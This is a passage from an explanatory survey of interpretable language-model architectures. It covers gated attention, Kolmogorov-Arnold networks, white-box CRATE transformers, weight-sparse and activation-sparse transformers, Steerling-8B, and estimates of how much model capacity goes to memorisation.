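Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested another solution. The researchers, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, multiplied each head's output by a gate:

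gated output = output × 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here z is a weighted sum of the numbers at the current position, with weights learned in training. Each number in a head's output has its own gate, which lies between 0 and 1. If z is −3, for example, the gate is about 0.05 and reduces that number to about 5% of its value. In the trained model, the gates averaged only 0.12.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained models with 15 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. About 2.5 billion of the weights were active for any one token. The gates added 201 million weights, so they also trained a model that used the same number of extra weights for more attention heads.

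| Version | Perplexity | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| 16 more heads per layer | 5.953 | – |
| Gates that can't go below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% |
| Same gates for every head | 5.801 | 30.1% |
| Separate gates for each head | 5.761 | 4.8% |

Separate gates almost eliminated the sink and raised the MMLU score from 58.8 to 60.8, while the extra heads lowered it slightly. The gain was smaller in models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, where the gated version had no more weights than the standard one. Perplexity fell from 6.18 to 6.13, and MMLU rose from 59.1 to 59.6.

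In the table, much of the improvement in perplexity came without removing the sink. Gates that couldn't go below 0.5 gave almost half of the improvement and left the sink nearly unchanged. Gates shared between heads gave 85 per cent of it, although 30 per cent of attention still went to the first token. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the gate's nonlinearity, which lets a head compute something more complicated than a weighted sum.

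The sink may matter more for very long texts. At 32,000 tokens, the gated and standard 1.7-billion-weight models scored almost the same on a long-text test. After the researchers extended both models to handle 128,000 tokens, the gated one scored 58.8 and the standard one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that standard models rely on the sink to balance their attention and that the extension disturbs this balance, but they have no rigorous explanation.

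The team found its design mainly by search. It tried more than 30 variants and worked out afterwards why the best one succeeded. The explanation had a precedent in a 2023 study, which used similar gates to let attention heads do nothing, so as to remove extreme values that made models hard to compress.

### An unintended gain from safety research

Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads because they hoped that understanding models would make them safer. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents H3 as a real example of such work helping to make AI more capable, a worry its author had previously known only in theory. The post notes that the H3 paper credits the induction-head paper, and that H3 can handle longer texts than attention with the same amount of computation. It adds that the induction-head work also inspired Hyena, which builds on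 H3.

One commenter replied that earlier advances credited to interpretability had not improved the best models or lasted as models grew, and attributed this to the bitter lesson. That was a reasonable view of H3 as a whole, since engineers soon moved on to other layers and most of the hybrid's success came from attention. It looks less convincing now that much larger models still use the short convolution.

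Another commenter argued that papers using interpretability to improve capabilities far outnumbered those using it for alignment, and recommended focusing on what models value or other questions directly relevant to alignment. Others thought that restricting publication would do more harm than good while the field was so far from producing dangerous advances. One of them added that people who doubt that reverse-engineering models helps with safety should be just as doubtful that it helps with capabilities.

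The experiments can't show how much credit the circuit research deserves, because that depends on how much sooner someone thought of a component because of induction heads. They only measure what the component adds to a model, such as H3's 3 points without attention or its 0.2 points in a hybrid. The research may have made only a small difference to the timing, since an automated search had already found a short convolution.

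## Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and white-box transformers

An architecture can also start from mathematics instead of from circuits in trained models. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) take their structure from a 1950s theorem about functions of several variables. White-box transformers take theirs from a formula that estimates how many bits it takes to store a dataset. Their designers describe both as readable and competitive with ordinary networks. Gradient descent still sets the weights in both.

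### Functions built from curves

Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that one can build any continuous function of several variables, on a bounded region, from continuous functions of one variable and addition. Multiplication looks like a counterexample, because it needs two inputs at once. But for positive numbers

x · y = exp(log x + log y)

The logarithm and the exponential each take a single number, and only the plus sign combines x with y.

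For n variables, the theorem needs just two layers of such one-variable curves, with 2n + 1 sums between them. The curves can be jagged, even fractal, and training may be unable to find them, so machine-learning researchers mostly dismissed the theorem as useless in practice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) revived the idea in *KAN* by allowing any number of layers. They argue that most functions in science are smooth and made of simple steps, so a deeper network could use smooth curves. The theorem covers only the two-layer form, so it doesn't guarantee that their deeper networks work.

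A KAN replaces the weight on each connection of an MLP with an adjustable curve, and its neurons only add their inputs, without applying a fixed function to the sum. Each curve is a spline, a chain of short polynomial pieces that join smoothly. A typical curve with five pieces has eight adjustable coefficients, while an MLP connection has one weight, so a KAN is smaller than an MLP only if it needs far fewer connections.

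### Reading a formula off a network

Liu and colleagues show how this works with the function

f(x, y) = exp(sin(πx) + y²)

Suppose a user has examples of this function's values but doesn't know the formula. The user trains a KAN with two inputs, five neurons in the middle and one output, which makes 15 curves. A penalty during training pushes unneeded curves towards zero. Four of the five middle neurons end up contributing almost nothing, and the software removes them. Three curves remain:

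| Connection | Shape of the curve | Result for x = 0.5, y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x to the middle neuron | Sine wave | 1 |
| y to the middle neuron | Parabola | 1 |
| Middle neuron to the output | Exponential | exp(1 + 1) ≈ 7.39 |

The user recognises the function from each curve's shape or picks from a list of candidates the software suggests. The software replaces each curve with a stretched and shifted copy of the chosen function, then trains the few remaining constants. The rounded result is e^(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)), the right formula.

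Training and pruning sometimes produced a smaller KAN than the researchers had built by hand. In relativity, two speeds u and v, as fractions of the speed of light, combine to give (u + v) / (1 + uv). Liu and colleagues needed five layers to build this formula by hand, but the trained and pruned KAN had two. Two layers are enough because one can convert each speed with a function, add the results and convert the sum back with the inverse function. Physicists already knew the converted speed as rapidity, but someone who didn't could perhaps have discovered it from the network.

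The formulas were less tidy on real data. One test was to predict a knot's signature, a whole number that helps mathematicians tell knots apart, from the knot's other properties. Researchers at DeepMind had earlier used a trained MLP to help find a short formula, a single fraction, that gives the right signature 83.1 per cent of the time. The best formula that Liu and colleagues extracted automatically from a KAN was right 84.0 per cent of the time, but it nests sines, tangents and exponentials inside each other, so it explains very little even though it can be read. They got something close to DeepMind's fraction only after they assumed that the answer was one polynomial divided by another.

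### The first claims about accuracy

Liu and colleagues also reported that, on 15 functions common in mathematics and physics, KANs were more accurate than MLPs with the same number of weights. On one differential equation, a KAN with about 100 weights had a hundredth of the error of an MLP with about 10,000.

In the knot task, a KAN with about 200 weights was right 81.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for DeepMind's MLP, which had about 300,000 weights. But another laboratory soon found that an MLP with only 60 weights could reach 80 per cent, so DeepMind's network was much larger than the task required. On 27 equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks, KANs and MLPs did about equally well on average.

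Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that KANs usually took ten times as long to train as MLPs with the same number of weights, which they regard as an engineering problem. They add that the differential equation may have been an unfair test, because its solution is the kind of formula that KANs represent well.

### Comparisons at equal size and equal computation

*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared the two types of network on 28 datasets, matching them on either the number of weights or the number of arithmetic operations.

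| Kind of task | Datasets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General machine learning | 8 | MLP better on 6, KAN on 1, about equal on 1 |
| Images | 8 | MLP better on all |
| Audio | 2 | MLP better on both |
| Text | 2 | MLP better on 1, no clear winner on the other |
| Formulas, equal weights | 8 | KAN better on 7 |
| Formulas, equal operations | 8 (the same) | KAN better on 2, MLP on 1, the rest about equal |

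The last two rows differ because splines take a lot of arithmetic. By the paper's formula for the official KAN code, a connection with five cubic pieces needs 262 operations, compared with 2 for an ordinary connection. *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) notes that the amount of computation depends on the type of curve, and there are now many variants.

Yu, Yu and Wang then tested which part of the design helps by replacing the fixed activation function in ordinary MLPs with splines, which are adjustable curves. These MLPs matched or beat the KANs on all eight formulas. The advantage on formulas therefore comes from the adjustable curves, and putting them on the connections, as the theorem suggests, seems to add almost nothing.

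Liu and colleagues had also hoped that KANs would forget less when learning something new, because changing one piece of a spline doesn't affect distant pieces. They tested this on a function of one variable. Yu, Yu and Wang used handwritten digits, training networks first on 0 to 2, then on 3 to 5 and finally on 6 to 9. Afterwards, the KANs recognised none of the digits from the first two stages, while MLPs with as many weights still recognised between 52 and 74 per cent of them.

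Later results are mixed. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) found that KANs were more accurate on 9 of 12 structured datasets, unlike the general machine-learning results in the table. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate, while the best KAN was much smaller and trained much faster. According to the paper, this large difference in size makes it hard to name a winner.

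### How much of the lead was tuning

In *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark*, Hashimoto, Murata and Ogiwara (2026) suspect that much of the disagreement comes from how researchers tune the networks. They trained networks more than a thousand times on a problem from nuclear physics. The network represents a field, which has a value at every point in space, and is trained to minimize the field's energy. In the main comparison, every training run starts from the same approximate solution, with an energy of 2.41627. The two types of MLP differ only in the fixed function their neurons apply, which is either tanh, an S-shaped curve, or GELU, a smooth version of max(0, x).

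| What they held equal | KAN | MLP with tanh | MLP with GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (the size of training steps) | 2.357053 | 2.357939 | 2.357197 |
| Number of training steps, best learning rate for each | 2.356997 | 2.357427 | 2.357048 |
| 30 seconds of training | 2.357219 | 2.357811 | 2.357120 |
| 120 seconds of training | 2.357028 | 2.357113 | 2.356989 |

In the first row, the KAN is ahead of the tanh network by about 0.0009. Switching the MLP to GELU reduces the lead to 0.00014, and tuning the learning rates reduces it to 0.00005. With equal training time, the GELU network is ahead after 30 seconds, but after 120 seconds the difference is too small to tell which is better. Even with faster KAN code written by Hashimoto and colleagues, a thousand training steps took 31 to 118 seconds, compared with 21 to 23 for the MLPs.

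At small sizes, between about 400 and 10,000 weights, the KANs still reached lower energies than GELU networks of the same size. In a harder version of the problem, the networks started from randomly placed lumps instead of an approximate solution. With three lumps and about 8,000 weights, the KAN succeeded in 19 of 20 runs and the MLP in 13. With about 13,000 weights, the KAN succeeded in 17 and the MLP in 16. MLPs found the lowest-energy solution for every number of lumps. An ordinary method that divides space into a grid solves the problem in minutes, so speed is no reason to use either network here.

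The smaller KAN in this harder test has 880 curves, too many for anyone to read as a formula. A person can recognise a sine wave and a parabola in a network with three curves. The KANs that people have turned into short formulas are therefore much smaller than the ones that compete on this problem.

### Layers derived from an objective

White-box transformers come from a group led by the computer scientist Yi Ma. In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) propose that a network should turn its input into lists of numbers that are compact and mostly zero. They derive an architecture called CRATE from this goal, with each layer taking one step towards it.

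The measure of compactness is the coding rate, an estimate of the number of bits needed to store the lists to a chosen precision. Each independent direction in which the lists vary adds

½ · log₂(1 + s)

bits, where s is the amount of variation relative to the precision. A direction with s = 15 costs 2 bits. Reducing s to 3 brings the cost down to 1 bit, and a direction with no variation costs nothing. The network should make the following quantity as large as possible:

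R − Rᶜ − λ · (number of nonzero entries)

R is the coding rate of all the lists together. Rᶜ is the sum of the coding rates within several small groups of directions, and it is low when the lists are compact within each group. Without R, the best solution would be to set every list to zero, which would erase the input. The constant λ sets how much sparsity matters. This sparsity is in the numbers that the network computes, whereas Gao, Rajaram and colleagues made the weights sparse.

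An image enters the network as a set of square patches, each represented by a list of numbers. Each layer first changes these lists in the direction given by the gradient of Rᶜ, which is meant to lower Rᶜ. After several approximations, this step resembles attention, because each patch takes in information from patches that are similar to it within a group of directions. An ordinary attention head uses three different tables of weights, two to compute the numbers used to compare patches and one to compute the information passed between them. The derivation gives one table for all three uses, so the head needs fewer weights.

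The layer then makes the lists sparser. If y is the list after the attention step, the new list is

max(0, y + ηDᵀ(y − Dy) − ηλ)

where D is a table of patterns that the network has learned, Dᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and η sets the size of the step. In the simplest case, D leaves every list unchanged, so the middle term is zero. The step then subtracts a small constant and turns negative results into zero. With a constant of 0.1, the list (0.9, 0.05, −0.3) becomes (0.8, 0, 0). This step replaces the MLP layer of an ordinary transformer and has one eighth as many weights.

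These steps change the lists for one image while the weights stay fixed. Gradient descent separately learns the groups of directions and the patterns from labelled images.

### Results against ordinary vision transformers

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues tested CRATE on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared it with ViT, the standard transformer for images.

| Network | Weights | Photographs classified correctly |
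|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 million | 71.5% |
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 million | 66.7% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 million | 72.4% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 million | 70.8% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 million | 71.3% |

At about 22 million weights, CRATE scored 1.6 points lower than ViT, which is close for such a simple design. But making CRATE larger had nearly stopped improving its score, and the largest CRATE network scored slightly lower than the smallest ViT despite having almost 14 times as many weights.

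In *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to the sparsifying step and changed it in three ways. Quadrupling the table of patterns raised accuracy by 5.3 points. Using a separate table to turn the sparse list back into an ordinary one added 2.0 points, and adding the result to the existing list instead of replacing it added another 0.7. Together, these changes raised a Base network's accuracy from 68.5 to 76.5 per cent with the same training, but roughly tripled its number of weights.

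The new version, CRATE-α, almost matched ViT at larger sizes. A Large network reached 84.6 per cent, compared with 85.2 for a ViT that needs about as many operations and runs at the same speed. But the changes made the network more like a ViT. The new block multiplies the list by a wide table, subtracts a constant, sets negative results to zero, multiplies by a second table and adds the result to the list. Apart from an extra refinement step in the middle, this is practically an ordinary MLP layer.

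CRATE-α was further behind on language. A version with 120 million weights had a perplexity of about 23, compared with 17 for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with 124 million. CRATE-α had finished only 55 per cent of its planned training, so the gap may be smaller after full training. In a smaller model, the extra flexibility helped without adding weights. A CRATE-α with 57 million weights reached about 27, while the original CRATE, with 60 million weights and more training, reached 29.

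### Whether trained layers follow the derivation

Each layer of a white-box transformer has a stated purpose, so researchers can check whether the layer achieves it. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues measured compactness and sparsity after each layer of trained networks. Both improved in most cases, and training strengthened the effect. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a book about this approach, reports that every layer improves both.

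Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found a mistake in the derivation of the attention step. For small s, the cost of a direction, apart from a constant factor, is roughly

s − s²/2

To reduce this cost, a layer should make s smaller. But the approximations behind CRATE's attention step drop the first term and keep only −s²/2, which falls as s grows, so the step spreads the lists out instead of compressing them. When Hu, Zou and Xu ran 12 attention steps in a row with random weights, each step increased the coding rate it was supposed to reduce.

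The complete CRATE network behaved better before training. On sets of small photographs, the objective improved over roughly the first nine layers and then got worse. Hu, Zou and Xu suspect that the sparsifying step does some of the compression. As training went on, however, the objective got worse at nearly every layer. They suggest that too much compression throws away useful information, which training restores. This makes it harder to say that a trained network works by optimising the objective, though it doesn't directly contradict the earlier measurements, which used different images and left out R.

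CRATE also deliberately departs from its derivation. In the derivation, the attention step uses the same weight matrix for its input and output, but the designers used a separate output matrix because it improved accuracy. Hu, Zou and Xu say that this sacrifices mathematical interpretability.

The objective may still be useful as a training signal. When Hu, Zou and Xu added it to the loss, accuracy on small photographs consistently improved. Yi Ma's approach has also led to designs with simpler layers. *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025) derives a transformer without MLP layers by treating each layer as a step that removes noise. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) uses the training loss to keep the lists varied, so the layers only have to make them compact and sparse.

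Yang and colleagues also offer a different kind of evidence that CRATE is readable. Although the networks learned only to classify photographs, their internal numbers trace the outlines of objects better than a ViT's do. On an automatic test of these outlines, scored from 0 to 100, a CRATE-α network got 1.1 and a ViT got 0.4, both very low scores. An outline also shows only where an object is, not how the network decides that it is a dog.

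### Principle, flexibility or tuning

The principle behind KANs explains very little of their gain. Learnable activation functions help with formulas, but an MLP can have them too, and better tuning removed most of the KANs' remaining lead in the physics problem. CRATE's principle contributed more, by producing a working transformer with few weights. But that network was less accurate than a ViT of the same size, and most of the later improvement came from loosening the structure the derivation prescribed. CRATE-α-Base reached 81.2 per cent, compared with 70.8 for the original, but part of that gain came from a new training recipe and a much larger set of images. Only the 8-point gain under equal training measures the changes to the architecture.

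KANs have a clearer practical use than white-box transformers. A scientist who suspects that a short formula connects a few input variables can train a small KAN and compare its curves with known functions to identify the formula. Slow training hardly matters for a network this small, and the scientist can check the formula against new data without having to trust the network.

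## Language models trained with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers so that each neuron would have few enough connections for a person to trace. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Ordinary models, in which nearly every weight is nonzero, are called dense.

The researchers trained these models on Python code that larger language models had written. A typical model has eight layers and reads up to 256 tokens. Each network starts dense, and its number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training.

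### How one model closes a quotation

Python programmers can put text between single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. In one of the sparse models, the circuit for this is small enough to describe completely. Suppose the code so far is print("hello, which the model reads as three tokens. The first MLP layer computes two numbers for each token, shown here with simplified values:

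| Token | print | (" | hello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an opening quotation mark? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Which type? (double = 1, single = −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An attention head in a later layer uses the first number to find the opening mark, then copies the second number from there, multiplied by a factor. If the factor is 0.9 and the second number is 1, the head adds 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 at the last position, which makes a double closing mark more likely. If the text had started with a single mark, the head would have added −0.9, making a single closing mark more likely.

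The circuit has 9 connections. Its two neurons and the two numbers used by the attention head have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers therefore think that someone could have found it by following connections, without knowing the task in advance.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over the whole text. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as a flat one. When they tested the complete model, it did often fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

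The explanation correctly predicted behaviour on new inputs, which is good evidence that it is right. But the researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they explained by hand, and chose ones that looked simple. The bracket circuit also has far more connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could easily trace it without knowing the task.

### Measuring how readable the models are

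To compare sparse and dense models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, an automatic pruning method removed as many parts of the model as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15, which means the model gave the right token a probability of about 86 per cent. The circuits left in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those left in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

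For a model of fixed width, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. A wider model has more places to put those weights, so training can produce more possible circuits, and each neuron has fewer connections on average. However, the wider model takes more computation to train.

Counting connections also favours sparse models. Pruning removes whole neurons, so if 10 neurons in one layer feed 10 in the next, a dense circuit has 100 connections between them, while a sparse one may have only a few. In a study of vision transformers, removing weights after training produced circuits with fewer weights but as many neurons and other parts as before.

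In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) measured circuit size by counting the circuit's parts instead. In two-layer models trained on simple stories, the sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense models on two of three tasks. On the third task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

Drori also found that pruning can produce a circuit that the model doesn't use. In one test, a model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right answer is "him" because the first person is male. Drori pruned the model using only sentences about a man and a woman. A circuit could then succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender, and pruning often found only this rule. The complete model must have worked differently, because it was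 right 81 per cent of the time when both people had the same gender.

Pruning even found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 parts were enough for over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".

Drori's pruning set the removed parts to zero, whereas the original method froze them at their average values, which may give more faithful circuits. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that sparse training is. But the sixteenfold difference also depends on pruning, so someone needs to remeasure it with a method that finds the circuits the model actually uses.

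### Why a model with few weights takes so much computation

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second this way, but only about 60 trillion with its more flexible circuits, which can skip scattered zeros. When more than about one weight in a hundred is nonzero, multiplying by the zeros is usually faster than skipping them.

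Training is also inefficient. A weight that is zero now may be among the largest after the next step, so the program computes a gradient for every weight. The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight. In a model with one nonzero weight in a thousand, nearly all of this computation and memory goes to weights that end up at zero. The researchers tried storing the averages only for the most important weights, but the models learned less well. Starting with a dense network adds more computation. Many neurons also stop responding to any input during training.

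One of the method's authors considers the estimate quite pessimistic, because the team focused on getting the method to work at all and put little effort into efficiency. Drori's version of the training code already runs about three times as fast. The author still thinks sparse training is unlikely ever to match the methods used for leading models. Even specially designed chips would need extra space for wires to connect scattered weights, so they would fit less computing power than chips for dense models.

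Size is another limit. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, still describes this limit and the amount of computation needed as unsolved problems.

### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

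Even if readable models can't replace dense ones, they might help explain them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model and connected the two with "bridges". Before every attention and MLP layer, one bridge translates the dense model's internal numbers into the sparse model's, and another does the reverse. Training rewards accurate translation. It also requires that switching between the models through a bridge partway through a computation gives nearly the same prediction as running the dense model alone.

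The researchers used the bridge to change the dense model's behaviour. They gave the dense model code with a double opening quotation mark, found the number in the sparse model that represents the type of mark, and changed it to the value for a single mark. When they translated this change through the bridge and applied it to the dense model, the model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar attempt to change whether the model ended a line with a colon worked less well.

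These are two simple tasks performed by a four-layer model. To save computation, the researchers suggest training a bridged sparse model on only one important kind of behaviour in a large model, such as deception.

### Explaining one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests whether a single description can cover everything a weight does in every circuit it belongs to. The method sets one weight to zero, finds where in a text the model's predictions change most, and has a language model write a short Python function that picks out such places. For one weight in the OpenAI model, the function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

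The next step tests the description by removing the weight, which raises the loss, and then restoring it on only part of the text. Restoring it only where the function applies must undo at least 75% of the increase, and restoring it everywhere else must undo no more than 25%. The function also can't apply to more than half of the text, because a description that fits nearly everywhere is uninformative. The "import" function passed easily because the weight had almost no effect elsewhere.

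The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed when tested on text the language model had not seen. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably across ten further samples.

| Model | Weights at zero | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | about 99% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | about 98% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
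| Drori's dense model, stories | none | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model, general text | none | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and a set of training texts. The share of weights that are reliably explained is about six times as large in the sparse model as in the other. The four tested models ranked in the same order whichever of four language models wrote the functions. But the percentages changed by up to 30 points, so they depend heavily on how good that language model is at explaining.

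Even in the best case, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights have no reliable explanation. Some may have a clear purpose that these functions can't express, such as responding to any phrase that refers to a person. A successful function also describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes. For example, one neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights respond to different kinds, such as one-digit or three-digit numbers. Researchers would still have to work out why the model distinguishes between them.

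### Few active neurons instead of few weights

Another constraint, which takes less compute, limits how many neurons can be active at once and leaves the weights dense. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 small language models on children's stories, varying the number of neurons in each MLP layer and how many could be active for each token. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, and only the 8 with the strongest responses stay active for each token.

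In a test of readability, a language model described a neuron from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to guess whether the neuron would respond to other texts. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 86.6% |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 66.7% |

The last row shows that width alone does little for readability. Width does make up for the loss of accuracy, however. Across the 35 models, the loss roughly followed

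loss = 1.70 / (M^0.038 × K^0.015)

where M measures the width of the MLP layers and K is the number of neurons allowed to be active. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 per cent, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide brings it back down.

The main model needed eight times as many MLP weights as the dense model with the same loss. That is a much smaller increase than 100 to 1,000 times the computation, but these are tiny models of very simple text, and the formula may not hold for larger ones. The constraint also guarantees less than sparse weights do, because it lets each active neuron connect to everything, while sparse weights limit the connections themselves. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this guarantee the big advantage of sparse weights, but says it comes "at a terrible cost".

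The small models also help explain why dense ones are hard to interpret. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers, each dense neuron combined the functions of about 150 sparse ones.

### Steerling-8B

The largest of these readable models is Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. It has about 8 billion weights, nearly all of them in an ordinary dense transformer. The readable part, which makes up only 4 per cent of the weights, comes just before the output. It divides the transformer's final list of numbers into three parts, so that the score of every possible next token is a simple sum:

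score = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

The known concepts are about 33,000 named topics and styles, such as a clinical tone. The model also learned roughly 100,000 discovered concepts, which have no labels. The remainder holds whatever the concepts miss. If a medical word gets a high score, a user can see how much each concept contributed and turn a concept up or down.

According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the concepts supply over 84 per cent of the contributions to the scores. This figure includes the discovered concepts, so it doesn't mean that people can read 84 per cent of each prediction. Even for a named concept, the sum doesn't show how the transformer computed that the concept applied.

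In the company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) measured how much the concept part raises loss by training smaller models with and without it on the same data. Loss fell with more computation in both, and they describe the difference as a small, fixed offset that doesn't grow with size. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the concept part makes up about 89 per cent of the weights in the smallest models, which distorts the fitted curves. The difference at 8 billion weights is extrapolated from smaller models, and Steerling's actual loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 they had predicted.

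The company also compared Steerling with open models of similar size. Steerling was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, and according to the release, comparable models used 2 to 7 times as much data. On average over seven benchmarks, Steerling beat LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B, two models from 2023 that used more computation. It came within about 10 per cent of the average score of a wider group of models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

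These comparisons can't isolate the effect of readability on performance, because the models also differ in data and design. Steerling is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Hiding too many tokens late in the main training run had damaged its MMLU score, but further training raised the score by 17 points, to about 47 per cent. Allen-Zhu's ordinary transformer of the same size reached 60.6 per cent after a trillion tokens. That gap may come from the training method or data instead of the concept part.

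In one smaller experiment, Madsen and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights without the remainder, so that everything had to pass through concepts. The model lost so much ability that they decided to keep the remainder. The method also requires labelled data, so the company had to build a system that marked concepts in more than a trillion tokens of text.

The concepts were not very useful for control at first. After the main training run, turning up a concept made it appear more strongly in the text than asking for it in the prompt did, but the writing got worse, and prompting had the better combined score. About a third of the concepts could not be activated this way. Extra training on steering improved the results in a later test. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling-8B and an ordinary language model, and concluded that methods of this kind can't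 correct language models' errors.

### What the price buys

The overhead of an interpretable model depends largely on how much of its computation has to be readable. In Steerling, only the last step is readable, and the concept part adds little to the compute needed to run the model. Limiting the number of active neurons makes individual neurons easier to describe, but it required eight times as many MLP weights in a small model. Sparse weights are meant to make every connection traceable, and they add by far the most overhead.

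Language models may be partly readable even without special training. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a computation in an ordinary language model can be described with about as few MLP neurons as sparse autoencoder features, and they used those neurons to trace circuits. A constraint on training is therefore useful only if it offers more than researchers can already get by analysing a dense model.

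Steerling beat two older dense models that had used more computation, but none of these studies shows that a readability constraint made a model better than an otherwise identical one without it. Gao considers having to train a special model a drawback, but accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean. On this view, a sparse model is a research tool, worth training if what people learn from it also applies to dense models. The mistake with long lists did carry over to dense models, but nobody has yet used a circuit from a sparse model to make a dense one better or more efficient.

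## How much of a language model's capacity stores memorised material

Making a model readable usually adds weights or computation. One proposal would instead use knowledge of what the weights do to make models much smaller. Its supporters think most of the weights in a large language model store facts and phrases from the training data. A program can look up facts when needed, so a model that kept only the weights used for reasoning could be a small fraction of the current size.

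### The cognitive core

Karpathy calls this reasoning part the cognitive core. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that a very good one might need only about a billion weights, while the leading models had about a trillion. It would keep general ways of thinking and detect when it needed to look something up. He thinks current models are so large because most of their training text from the internet is rubbish, so developers need very large models to compress it, and most of that compression is "memory work instead of cognitive work".

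Karpathy also suspects that everything a language model memorises makes it harder for the model to find general patterns. A model can memorise a string of random characters after seeing it once or twice, whereas people are bad at reciting text, which forces them to look for such patterns.

*A Technique of Pure Reason*, a LessWrong post, made much the same case a few weeks before Karpathy introduced the term. It states that most of a model's weights are thought to store facts, but cites no measurement. It also acknowledges that nobody knows how to make a model capable without also making it memorise, because every sentence of training text does both. One possible route is distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one. A commenter suggested giving the small model the relevant facts along with each training text, so that it would gain nothing by storing them.

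The argument works only if memorised material takes up most of the capacity and the rest can do its job without it.

### How many bits fit in a weight

Researchers measure capacity in bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues trained transformers on random data, which contains no patterns, so a model can reduce its loss only by memorising.

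Suppose each token is a random choice from 1,024 possibilities. Identifying a token then takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If the trained model gives the right token a probability of one quarter, identifying it with the model's help takes only log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the weights supply the other 8. Adding up these savings over all the training data gives the total stored. This total rises as the dataset grows, until the model reaches its capacity, which Morris and colleagues estimate at about 3.6 bits per weight for models built like GPT.

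This number depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that very small transformers stored only about 0.78 bits per weight in a similar experiment with random labels.

In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much language models memorise using facts instead of random strings. They invented people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Each fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person's name, "birthday" and 2 October 1996. With 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, there are 67,200 possible birth dates, so each date contains about 16 bits. A whole biography contains about 48 bits, not counting the name.

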